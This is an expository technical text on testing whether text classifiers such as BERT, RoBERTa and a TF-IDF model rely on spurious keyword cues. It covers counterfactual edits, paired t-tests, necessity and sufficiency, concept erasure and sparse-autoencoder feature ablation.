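Researchers have combined edits with other evidence for some years. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations* (2021) extracts the words that most affect a model's decisions, compares predictions across several datasets to separate spurious words from genuine ones, and then checks the result with edits that draw on outside knowledge. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the comparison works only if at least one dataset lacks the spurious pattern, which is unlikely when the datasets' creators followed similar procedures.

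### Deleting words from a fake news classifier

Deletion is easiest to interpret in a classifier that gives each word a single weight. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied such a classifier on a popular dataset of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. It is a logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts:

$$p(\text{fake} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

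Each word or two-word phrase adds its weight, multiplied by its TF-IDF value, to the log-odds of "fake", so the weights show which words the classifier uses. Deleting those words shows how well the classifier performs without them.

The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, an odds ratio of about 300,000. Yet removing the name from all articles before training lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9886.

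Verma then removed duplicate articles as well, which brought F1 to 0.9814, and deleted the words with the largest weights from the vocabulary, along with every phrase that contained them:

| Words deleted | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The first words removed included "said", "video", "image" and several weekday names. News agencies attribute statements and give the day, while the other outlets embed videos and credit pictures. Even without the top thousand words, the text still contains plenty of evidence about its publisher. Verma concludes that the classifier uses a whole editorial style as its shortcut, and that deleting any list of words cannot remove that style.

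Verma doesn't say whether the classifier was retrained after each deletion, and the interpretation depends on it. If the weights stayed the same, the original classifier had spread its reliance over many words. If Verma retrained it each time, the result shows only that other words can replace the deleted ones, and the original might have depended heavily on "said". This second interpretation also applies to "Reuters", because Verma removed it before training.

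Each article's subject category was an even stronger cue. A classifier given only the category scored a perfect 1.000, because the real articles have two category names and the fake ones have six others. The text classifiers were never given the category, so they can't have relied on it.

Classifiers trained on this dataset barely distinguished true statements from false ones. Verma trained three on the whole dataset and tested them on 1,267 fact-checked political statements from another source. They ranked a random false statement above a random true one 54% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Length may explain some of the failure, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles several hundred.

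One of the three was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It was nearly perfect on articles from the original dataset, but its performance fell more than that of the best word-count model when the topics changed. DistilBERT has no single weight per word to inspect or delete, so the analyst has to edit individual texts for models of this kind.

### A paired test on 100 messages

Suppose the analyst removes the rule's words from 100 support messages and runs the classifier on both versions. The probability of "urgent" falls by 6 points on average, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of edits, and $t$ is the mean divided by its standard error:

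$$\text{SE} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{100}} = 2, \qquad t = \frac{-6}{2} = -3$$

If the edits had no effect on average, a $t$ this far from zero would occur about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to −2 points.

The test is called paired because it compares each message with itself, before and after editing. Predicted probabilities vary a lot between messages, perhaps with a standard deviation of 35 points. If the analyst instead compared 100 messages containing the words with 100 other messages, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the same 6-point difference would give a $t$ of only −1.2.

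Very different patterns can have the same average. If the prediction fell by 60 points in ten messages and didn't change in the other 90, the mean change would also be −6, with a standard deviation of 18. In that case the classifier relies heavily on the words, but only in those ten messages, and the analyst can learn more by reading them than from the average.

With few edits, the test will often miss a real effect. Its power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If the true mean is −6 points and the standard deviation is 20, the chance of a p-value below 0.01 is roughly:

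| Edits | Standard error | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 4.0 | 12% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 200 | 1.4 | 95% |

With 25 edits, the mean has to fall by about 11 points to be statistically significant. A test this small therefore usually misses the effect, and when it does detect it, the estimate is nearly twice the true size.

### How UNMASK edits and checks a text

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test in UNMASK, the pipeline in which GPT-4o also wrote the rules. For MNLI, it works as follows:

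1. The researchers take sentence pairs from the training data that match a rule and have the label associated with it. For the negation rule, these are contradictions with a word like "never" in the hypothesis, the second sentence.
2. GPT-4o edits the pair so that the rule no longer matches, changing as little as possible. The prompt gives it the correct label, which the edit must preserve, and forbids it to simply swap in synonyms.
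3. Code runs the rule on the edited pair to confirm that it no longer matches.
4. Qwen3-32B works out the label of the edited pair without seeing the intended one, and a program compares the two.
5. If a check fails, GPT-4o tries again, with feedback and a record of its earlier attempts. It gets up to three such retries.
6. The classifier runs on the original and the edited pair, and the researchers compute the shift.

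The classifier counts as relying on a rule if the mean shift is a fall of more than 3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test compares the mean fall with zero, not with 3 points, so a fall of 3.1 points would pass if it were significantly different from zero.

(The paper's printed formula for the shift has a slip. It subtracts the edited text's probability from itself, which always gives zero. The rest of the paper makes clear that the shift is the probability after the edit minus the probability before.)

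The test counts each pair only once, even if GPT-4o produced several acceptable edits of it. The researchers used the same edits for all three training runs of both BERT and RoBERTa. Generating and checking the edits cost about $7.

In one published example, the original hypothesis was that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote this so that the temples "cannot use" the form because the style "is unknown". It also removed the word "all" from the premise twice, and four rules stopped matching.

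But "cannot" is also a negation. The code accepts the edit because the negation rule's list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats the two words alike, the edit removes the rule's words but leaves the negation in place, so the shift in BERT's prediction will understate how much it relies on negation.

### What the edits did to BERT and RoBERTa

BERT met the standard for reliance on nine of the ten MNLI rules, and RoBERTa met it on six. The table gives each rule's odds ratio, its mean shift in points, the number of sentence pairs, and $t$ for one training run of each model.

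| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | Pairs | BERT $t$ | RoBERTa $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | −4.84 | −4.84 |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | −4.52 | −4.20 |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | −3.85 | −3.53 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | −5.75 | −4.24 |
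| "Never", "none" etc. in exactly one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | −4.53 | −2.71 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | −4.16 | −3.02 |
| "There", "is" etc., then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | −3.13 | −0.11 |
| "And", "but" etc., then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | −3.39 | −1.67 |
| Opposite absolutes, e.g. "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | −2.81 | −1.38 |
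| "Always", "every" etc., then "never", "no" etc. | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | −1.64 | −1.52 |

The paper doesn't state which model the shifts belong to. They are probably BERT's, since RoBERTa's shifts were under 3 points for three of the rules in the table.

The odds ratio does not predict the size of the shift well. The rule with more than two shared words has the largest shift, −15.0 points, with an odds ratio of 3.49. "Always/every" against "never/no" has the highest odds ratio, 10.01, but a shift of only −7.4 points, and according to the study, neither model uses it. Negation has the lowest odds ratio and a similar shift.

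The large shifts for word overlap may partly reflect larger edits. Removing negation can mean changing a few words, but reducing a pair's overlap to at most two words can mean rewriting most of a sentence. The ban on synonyms makes little sense for the overlap rules, because reducing overlap while keeping the meaning requires using different words for the same things.

HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading, gives evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-4o's edits. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but the first doesn't entail the second. On non-entailing pairs of this kind, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. On two other kinds of misleading overlap, BERT scored 1.4% and 5.3%, and RoBERTa 30.2% and 40.7%.

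BERT therefore relies heavily on overlap, as the edits suggested. RoBERTa seems to rely on it much less, although the $t$-statistics for the overlap rules are nearly the same for both models. These statistics measure the strength of the evidence that the shift isn't zero, not the size of the shift.

For the rule with more than two shared words, the table gives both models the same $t$ (−4.84) and p-value (4.5 × 10⁻⁶). A copying error is more likely than two different networks producing identical values on 106 pairs, so it isn't safe to use these figures for RoBERTa unless the authors confirm them. Results for the other two overlap rules still suggest that RoBERTa responds to overlap to some extent.

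### The rule that neither model "uses"

A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on a rule, but the "always/every" rule that Ravuru and Srivastava cite is weak evidence for this.

The test had only 27 pairs. The researchers report a power of 0.34 for an effect of the observed size, but this assumes a p-value cut-off of 0.05. With the 0.01 cut-off they used, the power was only about 0.14. Detecting such an effect four times out of five at that cut-off would take about 120 pairs.

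They argue that the small effect, with a confidence interval that includes zero, is consistent with a model that doesn't use the rule. But relative to its standard deviation, this rule's effect on BERT was slightly larger than that of the negation rule (0.32 against 0.28), which they count as a cue that BERT uses. The main difference is that the negation rule had more pairs (421). This rule's mean of −7.4 points and $t$ of −1.64 give a 95% confidence interval of about −17 to +2 points, so the true fall could be larger than the one for word overlap.

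The rule failed in all three training runs of both models, but all six tests used the same 27 edits. If those edits were unusual, they would have affected every test in the same way.

The odds ratio is just as uncertain. The published precision (0.83), coverage (1% of contradictions) and p-value (0.018) are consistent with only six matching pairs in the held-out data, five of them contradictions. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.2 to 86.

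Any pair that matches the rule for "always/every" against "never/no" also matches the negation rule, because "never", "none" and "no" are all on the negation list. By default, UNMASK removes all matching rules together, so the edits usually removed the negation as well. The resulting shift of −7.4 points is close to the −7.9 for negation in general. BERT may treat these pairs like any others with a negation and ignore "always" in the premise. Testing this would require changing "always" while leaving "never" in place.

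For now, whether BERT uses this rule is unknown.

### Does only BERT use a rule?

The study calls RoBERTa "immune" to three contradiction rules that BERT relies on. But a significant result for BERT and a non-significant one for RoBERTa don't show that the models differ. Their shifts could be fairly similar, with only BERT's reaching significance.

Take the rule for opposite absolutes. BERT's mean shift of −10.1 points and $t$ of −2.81 imply a standard error of about 3.6 points. RoBERTa's fall was under 3 points. If it was 2.5, its $t$ of −1.38 implies a standard error of 1.8. The models then differ by 7.6 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

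$$\sqrt{3.6^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 4.0$$

The $t$-statistic for the difference is about 1.9, with a p-value near 0.06, which is suggestive but wouldn't meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01.

A direct test is easy because both models ran on the same edits. For each edit $j$, one subtracts RoBERTa's shift from BERT's,

$$D_j = \Delta p_j^{\text{BERT}} - \Delta p_j^{\text{RoBERTa}}$$

and runs a paired t-test on the differences. If the two models tend to react to the same edits, this test is more sensitive than the rough calculation above. Ravuru and Srivastava don't report one.

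The evidence for a difference is strongest for the rule that combines "there" or "is" with "no" or "none". RoBERTa's $t$ was −0.11, so its average shift was close to zero. This is surprising because every pair that matches this rule also matches the negation rule, which RoBERTa does rely on. RoBERTa may rely mostly on other negation words, such as "never" and "not".

Confidence can also make two models look more different than they are. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of a label by 1:

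| Probability before | Probability after | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | −23 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | −8 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −2 |

With the same change in log-odds, a model that starts at a probability of 0.95 would pass the 3-point cut-off, while one that starts at 0.99 would miss it. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, and if it is also more confident, that may explain some of its small shifts. Reporting the shift in log-odds as well would help show whether it does.

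### Other changes that come with the edit

The problem of removing several rules together isn't limited to the "always/every" rule. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is an upper bound on the effect of a single rule. This assumes that removing the other rules also lowers the probability. If removing one of them raised it, the combined shift could be too small. The nine rules that BERT relies on therefore can't be counted as nine separate shortcuts. BERT might respond to just a few things, such as overlap, negation and length, and several rules would still pass because their pairs also match one of these.

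An edit can also change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits, five per rule, and found that the original label was still correct for 45. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the classifier should lower the probability of "contradiction". If this happened in one edit out of ten and the probability fell by 80 points each time, the mean shift would be −8 points, about the same as for negation, even with a classifier that didn't rely on a shortcut.

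The real error is probably smaller, because all five failures were borderline. In some, GPT-4o softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 edits passed. But a fall of just over 30 points in one edit out of ten is enough to push the average fall past the 3-point cut-off. The sample is also small, so the true rate of label-preserving edits could be between about 79% and 96%.

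The label check can also bias the result in the other direction. In "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open", the negation creates the contradiction, so it is hard to remove without changing the label. Pairs like this are more likely to fail every attempt and drop out. In the remaining pairs, the contradiction will tend to have some other source, and the classifier may depend less on the negation.

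The original pairs also came from the data on which BERT and RoBERTa were trained. The models had already learned the correct labels for these exact sentences and may be more confident about them than about new ones, so almost any rewording could lower the probability, whether or not it removed a keyword. Using texts that the classifier has never seen would avoid this problem.

### An edit that leaves the keywords in place

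A control edit shows how much of the shift comes from editing as such. The experimenter has GPT-4o change about as many words in the same text, but keep the keywords and the label. The same checks apply, except that the code now confirms that the rule still matches. For the printer message, the control might be "Our printer is stuck, please ring me asap". The effect of the keywords is then the difference between the two shifts:

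$$\Delta p_{\text{keywords}} = \Delta p_{\text{removal}} - \Delta p_{\text{control}}$$

For the word-overlap rules, the control could replace a shared word with the same new word in both sentences, which would change the text while preserving the overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava report no such control for MNLI. Its absence matters most for BERT. If the published shifts are BERT's, the probability fell by at least 6.7 points for all ten rules, including the one that BERT supposedly doesn't use. One would expect this if any rewrite by GPT-4o lowered the probability by several points.

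There is some evidence against this explanation. On film reviews, removing keywords moved BERT's probabilities by less than a point on average, although a small edit may matter less in reviews because they are much longer than MNLI sentences. For one rule, GPT-4o's edits also barely shifted RoBERTa's probability, so they don't always lower it.

The best evidence that BERT uses the rules comes from retraining. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on texts balanced so that a rule no longer helped predict the label, the average shift in its predictions from removing the rules shrank by about 62%. If the shifts came only from rewriting the texts, this training shouldn't have reduced them so much, unless it made BERT less confident overall. So a good part of the shifts probably comes from the rules, but these results don't show how much comes from any one rule.

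In the support example, suppose the analyst runs a control edit on each of the 100 messages and finds that the probability falls by 4 points on average, compared with 6 when she removes the keywords. The difference is 2 points. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 1.5 and $t$ is −1.3. The original result, with a $t$ of −3, would have met UNMASK's standard for reliance, but most of the fall came from rewording the messages rather than from removing the keywords.

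## When the keywords are part of what the label means

Suppose a better-controlled test shows that the support classifier does rely on "asap". Whether that is a fault depends on what the company means by "urgent", which doesn't affect the shift in probability that the test measures. If it means that the customer wants a quick answer, "asap" is some of the best evidence available. If it means that a service is down, "asap" is a shortcut, because impatient customers also write it about invoices.

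### Three kinds of cue

Researchers often call any unwanted link between a word and a label spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that the term covers two different problems. A director's name has no bearing on whether a film review is positive. But if the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", nobody can work out the label without reading "not". Words that directly express the label make a third kind of cue:

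| Kind of cue | Example | Does removing it change the correct label? | Does adding it produce the label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant | "Spielberg" in a film review | No | No |
| Relevant but not decisive | "not" in a sentence pair | Often | Rarely |
| Expresses the label | "terrible" in a film review | Often, if little else in the review is negative | Usually |

Whether a keyword is part of what the label means depends on context. A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

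### Necessity and sufficiency for the label

Joshi and colleagues define the difference with two probabilities. Let $x_i$ be the word, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text and $y$ the correct label. $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the text would have after a change to the word:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ x_{-i},\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ x_{-i},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

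The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with both the word and the label loses the label when the word is replaced by another that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label gains the label when the word is put in. Averaging over texts gives one PN and one PS per word.

To estimate PN on MNLI, Joshi and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in replacements, then labelled 20 of the changed examples by hand. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for "!!", which they had added to some hypotheses as an artificial cue. Even if each figure comes from its own 20 examples, the 95% interval for negation is wide, about 0.58 to 0.92, but the gap between negation and "!!" is still far too large to be chance.

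They call a word spurious to the extent that its PS falls short of 1. Taken strictly, this definition makes every word spurious, because some context can override each one. They admit this and suggest treating a word with a high PS as genuine in practice.

These probabilities describe the correct label, whereas the edits to BERT and RoBERTa measured the classifier's output. An analyst needs both to judge whether a classifier uses a word properly. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) measures necessity and sufficiency for the output of hate speech classifiers. In its example, "I hate women", a perfect classifier should give "women" low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, and fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

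Each departure from this ideal goes with a different error. If an identity term is too sufficient, the classifier tends to flag neutral sentences that mention the group. If the term isn't necessary enough, the classifier tends to flag abuse of things that hate speech policies don't protect, such as cauliflower. A single importance score for "women" wouldn't show which problem a classifier has. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models' explanations of their decisions. The features most likely to change a decision when altered weren't always the most likely to preserve it when kept.

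### Testing a cue that ought to matter

If a cue is irrelevant to the label, any consistent shift in the prediction when the word is changed is a fault. But changing a negation can change the correct label, and a good classifier should then change its prediction too. UNMASK avoids this problem by accepting only edits that keep the label. However, if randomly replacing a negation changes the label about four times in five, most accepted edits have to make up for the missing negation in another way, as GPT-4o did when it wrote "cannot".

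Another approach is to keep the cue and change the rest of the text. HANS does this for word overlap. The difficulty is that the new context may be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue. Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy on non-entailing pairs from HANS with accuracy on high-overlap non-entailing pairs from MNLI itself:

| Model | HANS | MNLI pairs with high overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
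| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably", so some of BERT's failures on HANS must come from unfamiliar grammar. HANS scores alone therefore overstate how much BERT relies on overlap. BERT still does worse on non-entailing MNLI pairs than on entailing ones, where it scores 96.4%.

### How large should the effect be?

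If a word legitimately affects the label, training a classifier to ignore it will reduce accuracy. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that a word's effect on the prediction should equal its true effect on the label, which is not always zero. In their example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review is useful evidence when the review is ambiguous but can mislead a classifier when the review is clearly negative.

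One version of their method adds a penalty to the training loss. For a single cue it is

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x_{\text{with}}) - f(x_{\text{without}}) - \tau\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of the label, $\tau$ is the estimated true effect and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating $\tau$ is difficult, because reviewers who write "8/10" also write more praise, and a naive estimate credits the rating with some of the effect of the praise. Bansal and Sharma use an estimator that corrects for this. A company can also set $\tau$ to zero for a word that it wants the classifier to ignore on grounds of fairness, whatever the data show.

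A single target works better for a rating than for negation, because a rating nearly always pushes the label in the same direction. In the four pizza sentences, changing "was" to "wasn't" makes the "delicious" sentence negative and the "disappointing" sentence positive, so the average effect is zero. With $\tau = 0$, the penalty would discourage the classifier from responding to negation at all, and the classifier would get half of the sentences wrong.

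*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) gives each entry in a classifier's last layer a combined score for how necessary and sufficient it is. Such a score may undervalue negation, which is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

Eisenstein also points out that testing only whether the label responds to a word doesn't distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", so it can't explain why researchers distrust the negation and trust the adjective. He suggests that the explanation might come from considering many tasks together and preferring that each word directly affect only a few labels. "Delicious" fits that preference because it mostly affects sentiment, whereas negation affects almost any label.

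### Sentiment rules that BERT appears to ignore

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, using BERT and a single training run for each. The IMDB reviews are long, while SST-2 consists of single sentences averaging 19 tokens. Nearly all the rules UNMASK found are lists of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible" for negative reviews.

| | SST-2 | IMDB |
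| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean odds ratio of the ten rules | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Rules with enough texts to test | 5 | 8 |
| Rules that BERT was judged to use | 0 | 0 |
| Mean shift after removal, in points | −0.26 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 shifts was significant, even at the 5% level. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected this because sentiment words correlate with the label by virtue of being "what the task measures". They also conclude that BERT has "learned to ignore" these correlations, and present the result as evidence that the test can be used to distinguish keywords that are only associated with the label from keywords the classifier uses.

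These two explanations pull in opposite directions. If sentiment words are what the task measures, a good classifier should use them, and taking away their meaning should lower the probability a good deal. The edits, however, had to keep the sentiment. Here are three ways to edit one sentence, with invented probabilities:

| Edit | Sentence | Correct label | Probability of "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
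| None | The acting is terrible. | negative | 0.98 |
| Reword | The acting ruins every scene. | negative | 0.97 |
| Neutralise | The acting is improvised. | unclear | 0.60 |
| Reverse | The acting is superb. | positive | 0.03 |

UNMASK would accept only the reworded sentence. This classifier depends almost entirely on evaluative language, yet its shift is −1 point, so it would count as not using "terrible". GPT-4o is instructed not to swap in a synonym, but the edited sentence still has to express a negative opinion. The null result therefore shows that BERT doesn't need those exact words, not that it ignores sentiment words.

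Two other things could have kept the shifts small. A long IMDB review contains many other signs of the reviewer's opinion, so even deleting "terrible" might change little. BERT's probabilities may also be so close to 0 or 1 that even a sizeable change in log-odds moves them by less than a percentage point.

A classifier is more useful if it does not depend on exact words, since one that needs "terrible" would miss reviews that express the same opinion in other words. If a sparse autoencoder feature fires on both "terrible" and "ruins every scene", the classifier can rely on it heavily even when every keyword rule fails the rewording test. To test whether the classifier uses the meaning, the analyst needs to neutralise or reverse the sentiment of the texts and get new labels for the edited versions.

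### Erasing the sentiment rules from the activations

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a different intervention on IMDB. They used a method called LEACE, which removes the directions in the activations that let a linear classifier tell whether a rule matches. When they erased the eight rules that BERT supposedly doesn't use, accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%.

If BERT ignored everything connected with these words, erasing their directions should have done little damage. The paper attributes the fall to LEACE destroying BERT's whole representation of sentiment, a coarser change than removing a few words. This is plausible, but some information about sentiment must have survived, because 72% is still well above the 50% that guessing would give. The explanation also supports the alternative reading of the null result, in which BERT represents "terrible" together with other signs of a negative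 opinion and uses what they have in common.

The 20-point fall doesn't prove that BERT uses the listed words. The rules predict the label, so the directions that reveal a match will also carry information about the sentiment of the rest of the review. LEACE can also do general damage, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. Erasing the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the fall is specific to sentiment.

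Joshi and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind, using a different method to erase word overlap or "!!" from RoBERTa's representation. Accuracy on non-entailing pairs with high overlap fell sharply after they erased overlap, while erasing "!!" had no significant effect. But a classifier that handles overlap properly still has to represent it, so a drop in accuracy after erasing a cue can't show that the cue was a shortcut.

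### Toxic comments

CivilComments is a collection of online comments, labelled as toxic or not and marked for mentions of eight identity groups. All ten of UNMASK's rules passed the reliance test there, with far larger shifts than on MNLI. The shifts below are in percentage points. The last column is a judgement about the ordinary meaning of "toxic" and doesn't come from the study.

| Rule | BERT | RoBERTa | Relation to toxicity |
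| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 | usually expresses it |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 | depends on the rest of the comment |
| Terms about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 | mostly a topic |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 | depends on the rest |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 | depends on the rest |
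| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 | mostly a topic |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 | depends on the rest |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 | depends on the rest |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 | weak evidence of a personal attack |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 | weak evidence of anger |

Ravuru and Srivastava call all ten of these spurious, which is hard to defend for insults. An earlier paper, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), treated insults differently. It looked for misleading cues in 25,000 tweets but excluded every word in a hate speech lexicon because such words indicate toxicity. The remaining candidates included "white", "you" and "!".

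Identity terms are harder to classify. "Muslim" is irrelevant in "My Muslim neighbour is an idiot", which is just as insulting without it. But "Of course a woman parked like that" is sexist, and it wouldn't be if "woman" were replaced with "tourist". An identity term can therefore affect the correct label, but mentioning a group should not by itself make a comment toxic. A classifier that treats the mention as sufficient has learned a shortcut.

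The necessity of identity terms also depends on how the label is defined. It is fairly high for hate speech, which normally requires a protected target, and lower for "toxic", which also covers abuse of individuals.

A classifier can rely too heavily on a word even when the word is good evidence for the label. UNMASK's edits were meant to preserve the label, and a human reviewer agreed that they did in 49 of 50 sampled comments. Yet removing the insults lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points on average. This suggests that BERT often fails to recognise abuse without the listed words, the opposite of what happened with film reviews. But part of the fall may be appropriate, because an edited comment can be milder than the original and still count as toxic, and the binary label doesn't record the difference.

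### Insults and identity terms removed together

The figures for identity terms are probably much too high, because UNMASK by default removes all the matching rules at once. The effect is easy to see with four versions of one comment (again with invented probabilities):

| Comment | Probability of "toxic" |
| --- | --- |
| That Christian senator is an idiot. | 0.95 |
| That senator is an idiot. | 0.91 |
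| That Christian senator has no brain. | 0.42 |
| That senator has no brain. | 0.33 |

Removing both cues lowers the probability by 62 points, and UNMASK records this drop for the insult rule and for the religion rule. Removing "Christian" alone lowers it by only 4 points.

The seven rules about identity or social issues have shifts between −43 and −52 points. The shifts would probably be this similar if the edits usually removed the same group of words. Several rules also share keywords, such as "black" and "white", which appear in four of them.

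Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one rule and left the others matching. Nine of the ten rules passed, and the interjection rule failed with a p-value of 0.068. Identity terms therefore probably have some effect of their own. But the shifts in the table all come from removing rules jointly, so they don't show whether that effect is closer to 5 points or 45. Removing a single rule is also possible only in some comments, because if "black" is the only identity term in a comment, deleting it stops all four rules from matching.

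### What the distinction means for repair

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to repair the classifier. Their most successful method on CivilComments, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. Each rule divides the training comments into four groups by whether the rule matches and whether the comment is toxic. The method samples equally from the four groups and pools the samples for all the rules.

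Success is measured by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of test comments, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. For BERT, it rose from 58.97% to 71.84%. An earlier study that used the same method with hand-labelled groups reported 70.1%. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (1.94 points), so the rules seem to have worked about as well as the hand labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

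In the balanced sample for the insult rule, half of the comments containing "idiot" or a similar word are non-toxic, so retraining on them teaches the last layer to treat the word by itself as uninformative. That is appropriate for an identity term, but it discards useful evidence when the word is an insult. Worst-group accuracy can't fully measure any resulting loss of accuracy, because it groups comments by identity and not by whether they contain insults. Repeating the retraining without the insult rule, and comparing accuracy on insulting comments that mention no group, would show whether balancing on that rule lowers accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava report a similar comparison only for the interjection rule. Leaving it out raised BERT's score from 70.67% to 71.84%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

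Balancing also won't necessarily make a classifier equally accurate with and without a relevant cue. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high word overlap, with all three labels equally common. It did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailing ones, although overlap had no link to the label in its training data. The two kinds of pair require different knowledge, and learning that "the whole week" means "the entire week" doesn't help with a pair that depends on northern Canada being cold. When Joshi and colleagues instead trained it only on pairs containing "!!", again with balanced labels, accuracy hardly differed between pairs with and without "!!".

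Suppressing a cue can make a classifier miss more toxic comments, as happened with another repair method, product of experts. This method trains a small model on the rule matches alone and combines its predictions with BERT's during training, so BERT gains less from learning what the rules already predict. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's rules with three simpler ways of finding cues. For all eight identity groups, UNMASK's rules made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by 0.9 to 5.9 points.

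They think the rules suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. The classifier then wrongly flags fewer harmless comments that mention a group, but it misses more of the abuse aimed at that group. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than 0.6 points between the methods, so the choice of rules mostly determined which mistakes the classifier made. A forum has to decide whether it would rather remove harmless comments about a group or leave abuse of that group online.

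## Changing the feature inside the model

If deleting "asap" lowers the probability of "urgent", the support classifier relies on the word. But the word may affect the output without going through the urgency feature. To test whether the feature contributes, the analyst has to change the feature itself at the cut and run the upper part of the network on the result.

### Subtracting one feature

The autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of features plus whatever it failed to rebuild:

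$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

The last term, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, is the reconstruction error. To ablate feature $i$, the analyst subtracts its contribution and leaves everything else alone:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

If the urgency feature has an activation of 5 on the token "asap", she subtracts 5 times the feature's direction from the model's activation at that token. Tokens where the feature is inactive don't change. Liu and Deng point out that every other component stays the same, so any change in the output comes from removing this feature's contribution.

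A simpler procedure runs the upper part on $\hat{h} - z_i d_i$, which removes the reconstruction error along with the feature. This error is not always small. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M. When Le Bail and colleagues replaced activations with the reconstructions of a standard autoencoder, without ablating anything, BERT's predicted label changed on 2.6% of texts and Llama's on 11.1%. Their ablation figures compare two reconstructed runs, one with the feature and one without, so they don't count this disturbance as an effect of the feature. But they apply to the reconstructed classifier, which for Llama already disagrees with the original on one text in nine.

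Ablating thousands of features one at a time takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects first. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output, such as the log-odds of "urgent". Then

$$m(h - z_i d_i) - m(h) \approx -z_i \, d_i^\top \nabla_h m$$

The gradient $\nabla_h m$ measures how $m$ responds to small changes in the activation, and one backward pass through the upper part gives the estimate for every feature at the cut. A feature has a large estimated effect if it is strongly active and the later layers respond to its direction.

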